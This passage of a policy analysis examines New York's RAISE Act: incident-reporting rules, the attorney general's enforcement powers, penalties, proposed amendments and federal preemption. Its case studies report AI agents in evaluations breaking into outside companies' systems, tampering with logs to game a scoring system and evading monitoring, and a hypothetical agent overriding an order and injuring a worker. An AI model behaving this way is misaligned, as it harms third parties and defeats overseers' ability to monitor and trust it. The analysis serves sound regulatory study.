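A developer could cover all of that in three sentences. The list doesn't include the name of the model, the safeguards that were in place, the cause or whether the danger is over. Arnold and Llerena have a longer list of what a government would want to know after a serious incident, including how and how quickly the company detected it and whether there were earlier warning signs. Unless the office requires these details by regulation, a developer can choose whether to add them in an amended report.

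Members of the public can also report suspected incidents, and the office may pass their reports to other authorities, according to WRFA. The most useful reports would probably come from a developer's employees or from companies that an AI agent had attacked, but people outside the developer will often lack the facts. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, it knew that an AI agent was responsible, but OpenAI had not yet said that its agents had done it.

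The office must review the reports that developers send, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. The difference is practical, since the public could send more reports than the office has time to read. If 2,000 people reported alarming chatbot conversations and each report took 20 minutes to read, one person would need 667 hours, or about four months, to read them all. The office should sort these reports instead of ignoring them, because a report from a company that was hacked could be among them. Ziosi and colleagues say that how California sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risk for years, and the same is true of New York.

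The office must review a developer's report, consider sending it to the attorney general where appropriate, and include anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed in its annual report. The office decides how else to respond. The act doesn't require it to investigate, reply to the developer or warn anyone, and doesn't authorise it to order a model offline. The act lets the office send reports to other government bodies but doesn't mention warning a private company whose systems a model has entered.

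The act sets no deadline for the office to review reports. A developer has three days to report an incident, but the office could read every report six weeks after receiving it and still comply. Hochul's administration could fix this without a new law by committing to read each report within a few hours. That would require enough staff to cover all 168 hours of the week, which is more than four full-time people.

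If the office recognises a federal reporting system as a substitute for its own, developers that use the federal system must still send New York a copy of each report when they file it. Breaking the federal standard would then also break the state's law.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two sets of incidents from 2026 are good tests of the act's definition of a safety incident, although the act doesn't apply to anything that happened that year. The first is the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills.

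Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned from a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In a summary of the same name, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents also tried to tamper with logs so that the test's scoring system would accept their cheating.

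The break-in caused no physical injury and only limited financial harm, so it doesn't fit the categories for stolen weights, catastrophic harm or loss of control. The remaining category is deception, which has three conditions.

One condition is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, couldn't tell from public accounts whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. The attempted log tampering, which became public a month later, makes this condition much easier to meet. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scoring system, which isn't a safety control. But logs are also one of the main ways a developer finds out what its agents have done.

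The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the California version of this clause as ruling out the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In Mother Jones' *OpenAI hacking fiasco exposes "deeply insufficient" system to protect the public* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, made a related point about the facts, saying that the system was doing the type of thing OpenAI was testing it to do. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to find out whether agents would deceive the company. Their reading fits the text better, because the exclusion is for a test "designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving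 the developer.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because the break-in did far less damage than the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses described in the act. But the condition is about risk, and an incident can reveal a large risk while causing little harm. Hundreds of agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision. These are two of the three kinds of conduct in the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

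So the break-in was arguably reportable as deception, more clearly so after the August findings. OpenAI's lawyers could have defended not reporting it, but a cautious company would have filed a report.

California officials reached the opposite conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Snow spoke 16 days before the investigators published, and California's view doesn't bind New York. New York's office may still be tempted to follow it, because California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena note. European law may be broader. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act, though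 future ones may not be.

New York would also have to show that the unreleased model behind most of the agents had a connection to the state. Hugging Face is based in New York City, so the state might argue that the model was operating there when it attacked the company. That argument would be weak if the servers were elsewhere.

It is hard to tell when the 72 hours would have started. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. If OpenAI had made the connection at noon on 18 July, for example, its report would have been due in New York at noon on 21 July and in California on 2 August.

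But the 72-hour period could have started earlier. The deception category concerns what the agents did to OpenAI, so staff might have had enough facts before they knew that Hugging Face was a victim. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and the outside investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. To apply the 72-hour rule, a regulator would need to know what staff saw in those weeks.

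### The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It added a fourth case on 9 September. In its September assessment, Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had left them online.

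These cases probably weren't reportable under any category. Anthropic described no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. The fourth category requires deception. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

That result is awkward because a reckless agent can do as much damage to the company it breaks into as a deceptive one. Deception is arguably a worse sign for the future, because a developer can't rely on monitoring that its own models undermine. But other developers could also learn from Anthropic's configuration mistake, and a major reason for collecting reports is to learn from incidents before they become disasters.

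OpenAI has since proposed wording that would cover both companies' cases. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants California to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. New York's legislators could use similar wording to define a fifth kind of reportable incident. The office would then only have to establish what happened to the victim, which is much easier than deciding whether a model was being deceptive.

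If Anthropic's cases had been reportable, the 72-hour reporting period would have started when the company found them in its records, possibly long after the intrusions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first automated search, covering 141,000 test transcripts, missed the fourth case. The period for that case would therefore have started later than for the rest. The company later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other cases.

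The act doesn't require a company to search its old transcripts, and a company that never does may never learn the facts that start the reporting period. A careful company therefore takes on reporting duties that a careless one avoids. It is also unclear when the period starts if monitoring software flags an incident on Saturday and no employee reads the alert until Monday. The office could issue guidance that the period starts with the alert, though a developer might dispute that software can "learn" anything on its behalf.

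### Three days or fifteen

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The duty covers all frontier developers, as New York's does. They can submit reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

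The case for the longer deadline is that the people who understand an incident are usually the ones trying to stop it, and that an early report may be wrong. In the pump example, a company that reported on the first morning would have wrongly blamed a valve. Arnold and Llerena think that many events, including the Hugging Face break-in, could be reported on a more relaxed timetable.

New York's three-day reporting deadline is better than California's 15-day one. Neither allows enough time for a full investigation, which METR acknowledges could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, though a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. Both state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, so California's extra 12 days don't oblige a developer to provide more detail. A developer can write a few sentences in three days, and the office would hear about a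 continuing danger while there was still a chance to do something about it.

The office is more likely to receive too few reports than too many, because the definition of a safety incident is so narrow. A short deadline could still produce too many, since a large developer risks a penalty for failing to report an incident but none for reporting something trivial. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with that state's law.

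Arnold and Llerena suggest that when fast reporting would interfere with the response, companies send a simple notice first and a fuller report once they have dealt with the incident or when officials ask for it. New York could do this by keeping the 72-hour notice and using its rulemaking power to require a detailed report, perhaps 30 days later. Adding new kinds of incident by regulation would be harder, because legislators wrote the list of incidents themselves.

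The office could still invite developers to report near misses voluntarily, as pilots in the United States do through a confidential system run by NASA. Some companies might agree, since OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their incidents without a state law forcing them to. They would want to know who could read the reports, though. The act exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests, but it might not exempt reports of lesser events.

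## Enforcing the law, and the limits of the office's power

DIGIT can penalise a developer only over its registration, at $1,000 a day, or over an unpaid cost share. For other breaches of the act, such as hiding an incident, Attorney General Letitia James has to sue the developer and convince a judge. New Yorkers elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so Hochul can't order James to bring or drop a case.

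### What the attorney general can sue over

A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Only large frontier developers face these penalties. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, James can sue such a company if it:

- fails to publish or send a compliant document that the act requires, such as a safety framework or a quarterly risk summary;
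- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own safety framework.

A false statement doesn't count as a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that called a model safe after careful tests would have a defence if the tests later turned out to be wrong.

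Of the duties on this list, only the duty to comply with the framework concerns how a company handles its models rather than what it files or says. Unfortunately, it also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because James will struggle to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" testing.

A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the act sets no penalty if it doesn't. James would have to rely on general laws, such as the state's ban on deceptive business practices.

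The act doesn't specify how to count violations. A company that missed its first four quarterly summaries could owe up to $10 million if each counts as a separate violation: $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three. But a company that published no framework for a whole year might owe only $1 million, because the penalties don't accrue daily.

Failing to register may also expose a company to the larger penalties. A disclosure statement is arguably a document the developer must "transmit", and the act describes the daily penalty as additional to any other. The company would answer that legislators meant the separate, much smaller penalty for registration to apply instead of the larger ones.

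### From a missed report to court

Suppose the invented developer from the pump accident, whose AI agent overrode an order and scalded a technician near Albany on 1 March 2027, has $3 billion in revenue. Its managers keep blaming the valve even after an engineer shows them the log. The incident report is due at DIGIT by 16:00 on Thursday 4 March, but nobody sends one. A week later, the company tells a newspaper that its AI had nothing to do with the injury.

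DIGIT's staff have no reason to expect a report. In May the engineer sends the log through the attorney general's confidential whistleblower portal, and the attorney general's lawyers now want the company's internal messages. The RAISE Act grants no subpoena power, but section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general investigate and sue businesses for repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. A missed report followed by a false public statement would probably justify a subpoena.

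If the messages support the engineer's account, James can sue in the state's Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name. She would have to prove that the company is a large frontier developer, that the accident was a critical safety incident, and that staff knew enough on Monday afternoon to start the 72-hour reporting period. The company's best defence is that the agent malfunctioned but nobody lost control of it, since the act doesn't define "loss of control". It could also blame whoever installed the valve, because the act preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm, but that wouldn't excuse the company's failure to report.

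James could seek up to $1 million for the missed report and $3 million for the statement to the newspaper. If the company also broke a promise in its framework that a senior executive would review every loss of control within a day, she could seek another $3 million. The total of $7 million is about 0.23 percent of the company's revenue. A judge would probably award less because only one person was hurt, and the company might well settle before trial.

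None of that money would be a penalty for the burn. If the company had reported on time, told the truth and followed its framework, it would have owed nothing under the act. The technician can't sue under the act because it creates no private right of action, but it leaves other legal remedies in place, so an ordinary injury claim might still be possible.

### The attorney general's AI unit

On 17 November 2026, James announced a dedicated team for such cases, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET). StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that it will be led by Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel for the Economic Justice Division of James's office. The unit sits in that division and will work closely with the office's Bureau of Internet and Technology, Crowell & Moring reports.

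Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes the unit as apparently the first state enforcement team focused solely on AI. The unit was still hiring attorneys in late November, so James and DIGIT are building their teams at the same time.

The unit will enforce the RAISE Act as well as laws on data security, intimate images, AI-generated performers in advertisements, and chatbots that talk to suicidal users. Its lawyers will also draft policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in James's office. Complaints about scams and chatbots will probably far outnumber those about frontier models, because the RAISE Act covers so few companies.

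But the wide remit lets James use other laws against conduct that the RAISE Act misses, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 probably weren't reportable incidents under the RAISE Act, but breaking into someone's computer can be illegal however a developer classifies it. However, the hacking law generally requires intentional access, and a company whose agents got online through a configuration mistake would deny that it intended any. According to Legal 500, states that have sued over AI agents' intrusions or are considering it have generally relied on consumer protection law.

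The whistleblower portal may become the unit's best source of evidence. On 17 September, James issued an alert asking workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Complaints are confidential, and Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* advises companies to expect them from contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Workers can already use the portal, since James has other laws to enforce before January. But confidentiality doesn't protect someone whose employer works out who sent the tip, and the RAISE Act adds no protection against retaliation.

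James doesn't have to wait for DIGIT before she sues. DIGIT must consider sending her incident reports and quarterly summaries where appropriate, but it can decide not to. The act doesn't require James to tell DIGIT about whistleblowers' tips, which could be a problem because DIGIT reviews safety frameworks without any power to inspect a company. If an employee told James that a developer had faked a test, DIGIT's reviewers would want to know before they read the developer's next filing.

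A written agreement between the two offices could settle what each passes to the other, and how quickly. No such agreement appears in news reports on the unit's launch. An agreement should also cover evidence, because a confidential risk summary could become public in a lawsuit unless the judge seals it. Developers will write more frankly if they know when that might happen.

### The penalties in proportion

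A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.002 percent for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent, had about $400 billion in revenue in 2025, so it takes in $1 million about every 80 seconds.

Measuring a penalty as a percentage of revenue can mislead, because a company deciding whether to break a rule would compare the penalty with what it gains. Suppose a developer's framework promises two weeks of outside testing before each release, and its new model will bring in $10 million a day. Skipping the tests would add $140 million in sales. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be less than 1 percent of that.

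Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, providers of general-purpose models can face fines of up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion.

Defenders of New York's penalties can reply that the money isn't the main deterrent. A lawsuit by the attorney general would be national news and could expose a company's internal messages to customers, investors and journalists. People who were harmed could use the same evidence in their own suits under other laws. California could also seek penalties if the conduct broke its act. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers might reasonably avoid the one accused of lying about safety.

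The registration rule adds less pressure than it may appear to. A large developer can't lawfully operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, but breaking a safety framework or hiding an incident doesn't cancel the statement. A company that lost a case against James could go on operating in New York the next day.

The penalties are probably large enough to get big companies to publish documents and file reports, which costs them very little, but they are too small to make a company keep an expensive promise when a competitor is about to release a better model. The law then depends heavily on publicity, which works only if someone finds out that the company broke its promise.

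### What the state can't order

The New York State Senate's text of the act has no provision that lets DIGIT withdraw a model, delay its release or make a developer hire an auditor. DIGIT also can't order a company to strengthen a weak framework, and it probably can't use its power to write rules to make companies commission audits.

James can't obtain such orders under the act's penalty section, which allows only monetary penalties. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, along with court orders against the developer, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The March amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent and dropped the court orders.

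The attorney general may still be able to get a court order another way. Section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which gave her the subpoena in the pump case, also lets her ask a judge to stop a business's repeated or persistent illegal acts. The RAISE Act doesn't limit remedies under existing law, so she could argue that several breaches of it justify such an order. Her case would be much weaker after a single breach. The company would answer that legislators deliberately removed court orders from the act. No court has had to decide the question.

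Suppose DIGIT's staff read in a quarterly summary that an internal model has twice disabled its monitoring, and learn that the company will release the model on Monday. They can phone the company's registered contacts and alert James and other agencies. If the company's framework permits the release, nobody can use the act to stop it. If the framework forbids it, James can seek a penalty afterwards, but would have to rely on the Executive Law to try to block the release.

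### RAISE Act 2.0

Gounardes and Assembly Member Jordan Wright introduced a bill in late October 2026 that would give the state several of these missing powers. Under the RAISE Act 2.0, James could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York, StateScoop reports. DIGIT could limit the computing resources a developer uses for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. State-licensed independent examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments.

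The bill would also change who has to comply, covering frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, whatever their revenue. Company B from the earlier examples, which had $120 million in revenue and a very large model, would come under the heavier duties if it had spent that much. This would close one of the original act's stranger gaps, since a company can build a dangerous model before it earns anything.

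The bill would require developers to report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, and to tell the state within 72 hours about significant increases in a model's risk or its ability to automate research. Unlike most incident reports under the present act, these would be required even if no one had been hurt. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that the bill would also require annual outside audits and a senior officer's certification of filings. Having to certify filings would probably lead executives to ask more questions before signing.

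Penalties would accrue daily. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a similar daily maximum in a draft federal bill from June. The table compares what a company could owe if it failed to publish a required framework for 30 days, counting the lapse as one violation under the two laws without daily penalties.

| Law or proposal | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation |
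|---|---|---|
| New York's June 2025 bill | $10 million | $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million | $3 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | $30 million | $90 million |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | $30 million | $30 million |

Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, supports the New York bill. Ben Snyder, its director of state policy, told StateScoop that independent examiners need the same technical background as a company's researchers, or the company could run "circles around them". DIGIT is at the same disadvantage when it reviews frameworks. Illinois will require audits from January, and StateScoop reports that Newsom ordered California officials in September to speed up an auditing system there.

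The audits and daily penalties look like sensible additions. The computing limits would be much harder for DIGIT to use. Staff would have to judge how much computing is too much for a particular company, and a mistake could cost that company billions of dollars. They would also be regulating data centres that are mostly in other states, which would make the power an obvious target for a lawsuit. DIGIT has a budget of $10.4 million and one publicly named full-time employee, so it isn't ready for that job.

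The bill has little chance of passing this year. New York's legislature finished its regular session in June, and bills lapse when its two-year term ends in December, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce it again in January. Hochul promised in September to build on the first act, but the reports on the new bill don't give her position. The sponsors lost their ban on risky deployment when they negotiated the first act with her, which suggests that she may ask for a narrower version of this bill.

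### The White House's objection

Some New York legislators want to give DIGIT more power, but the Trump administration argues that states shouldn't have most of this power. A White House official told Spangler in September that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation and the country's lead in AI. The official added that the most restrictive states shouldn't set policy for everyone.

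The technology industry makes a similar case. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued at a conference in December that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The group's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

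Hochul responds that New York is helping to create a common standard while Washington does nothing. When she signed the act, she said it built on California's law to create a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states, CIO Dive reported. Shortly before Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws, Gounardes and Bores said more bluntly in a statement that the order would let technology companies profit without regard for safety (Gounardes and Bores, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*).

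New York has the better argument on the RAISE Act itself. The act's definitions mostly match California's, and a company can satisfy both states' reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. The cost to small businesses is barely relevant because the act's main duties start at $500 million in revenue. Crowell & Moring even says that the New York, California and Illinois laws have together created a de facto national standard.

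The White House would have a stronger case against the RAISE Act 2.0. If New York limited a company's computing and California didn't, the company might have to train less everywhere to comply. The RAISE Act addresses catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes broad federal preemption but said at the same conference as Schruers that Washington should handle those risks.

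### The executive order and the courts

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" would also lose access to certain federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

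The order doesn't ban states from enforcing their AI laws, though StateScoop's article on James's unit describes it that way. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating the task force can't by itself displace a state law. Congress can override state rules by statute, as it did for airline prices and routes, but the president has to persuade a court.

The Justice Department announced the task force in an internal memo in January 2026. The memo lists several grounds for suing, including that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations override it (CBS News, *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*). A second Justice Department task force, created in November 2026, instead coordinates the department's own enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new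 task force to police AI misuse*).

Reports up to early December 2026 mention no federal suit against New York over the RAISE Act. The Justice Department's best-known case was in Colorado, where Elon Musk's xAI sued in April over a law against discrimination by AI systems. The department joined the case two weeks later, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. Colorado replaced the law in May before the court ruled, so the case set no precedent on how far states can regulate AI.

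The department's argument against Colorado's law doesn't apply to the RAISE Act, which is a likelier reason for the lack of a suit against New York than the Act's January start date. The department claimed that Colorado's law compelled and authorised discrimination based on race, sex and religion, and the RAISE Act has nothing comparable. The start date doesn't explain the lack of a suit, because the Colorado suit came more than two months before that state's law was due to take effect.

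xAI's own arguments are a greater danger to New York. It objected that Colorado's disclosure requirements compelled it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and a developer could object to publishing a safety framework on the same ground. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report on their content policies probably violated the First Amendment. New York would answer that a framework describes a company's safety procedures, which is closer to factual product information than to opinions about hate speech.

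xAI also argued that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders. A similar claim against New York would be harder to win because the act covers only models with some connection to the state. The Supreme Court also rejected a broad version of the argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's rules on how farmers elsewhere raise pigs for pork sold in California.

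The RAISE Act has a severability clause, so if a court struck down one part, the rest would survive. For example, DIGIT could still receive incident reports if a court struck down the requirement to publish frameworks.

The administration can also pressure states without going to court. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI safety bill, which resembled New York's act. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Such a letter has less influence on Democrats in Albany, and Hochul signed the RAISE amendment in March.

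### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress is a more serious threat to DIGIT than the task force, because a federal statute could remove most of the office's work at once. So far, attempts to pass one have failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House tried again in March 2026 with a framework asking Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The framework would let states keep their general laws on matters such as consumer protection, but that exception may not cover the RAISE Act, which is aimed specifically at AI developers.

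The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In September, Trahan's office said New York's frontier safety law would be "federalized", according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

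If Congress passed that version, DIGIT could lose the safety frameworks, the quarterly summaries and the incident reports. It might keep the register of developers, since registration isn't one of the three subjects, but a list of companies would be of little use without the duties that go with it. The ban would almost certainly cover the RAISE Act 2.0's audits too.

Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she released an outline under which the federal law would set a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

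The November elections make full preemption less likely. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers from January, but not the two-thirds needed to override a veto by Trump. Congress could therefore pass a law that preserves stronger state rules and Trump could veto it, in which case DIGIT would continue as before.

Even with a federal floor, it would be difficult to decide which state rules count as more protective. Suppose the federal law required audits but gave developers 15 days to report an incident. New York requires no audits but allows only 72 hours. If courts compared the laws rule by rule, New York could keep its shorter deadline and developers would face federal audits too. If they compared the laws as a whole, New York's might count as weaker, and DIGIT could lose the 72-hour rule.
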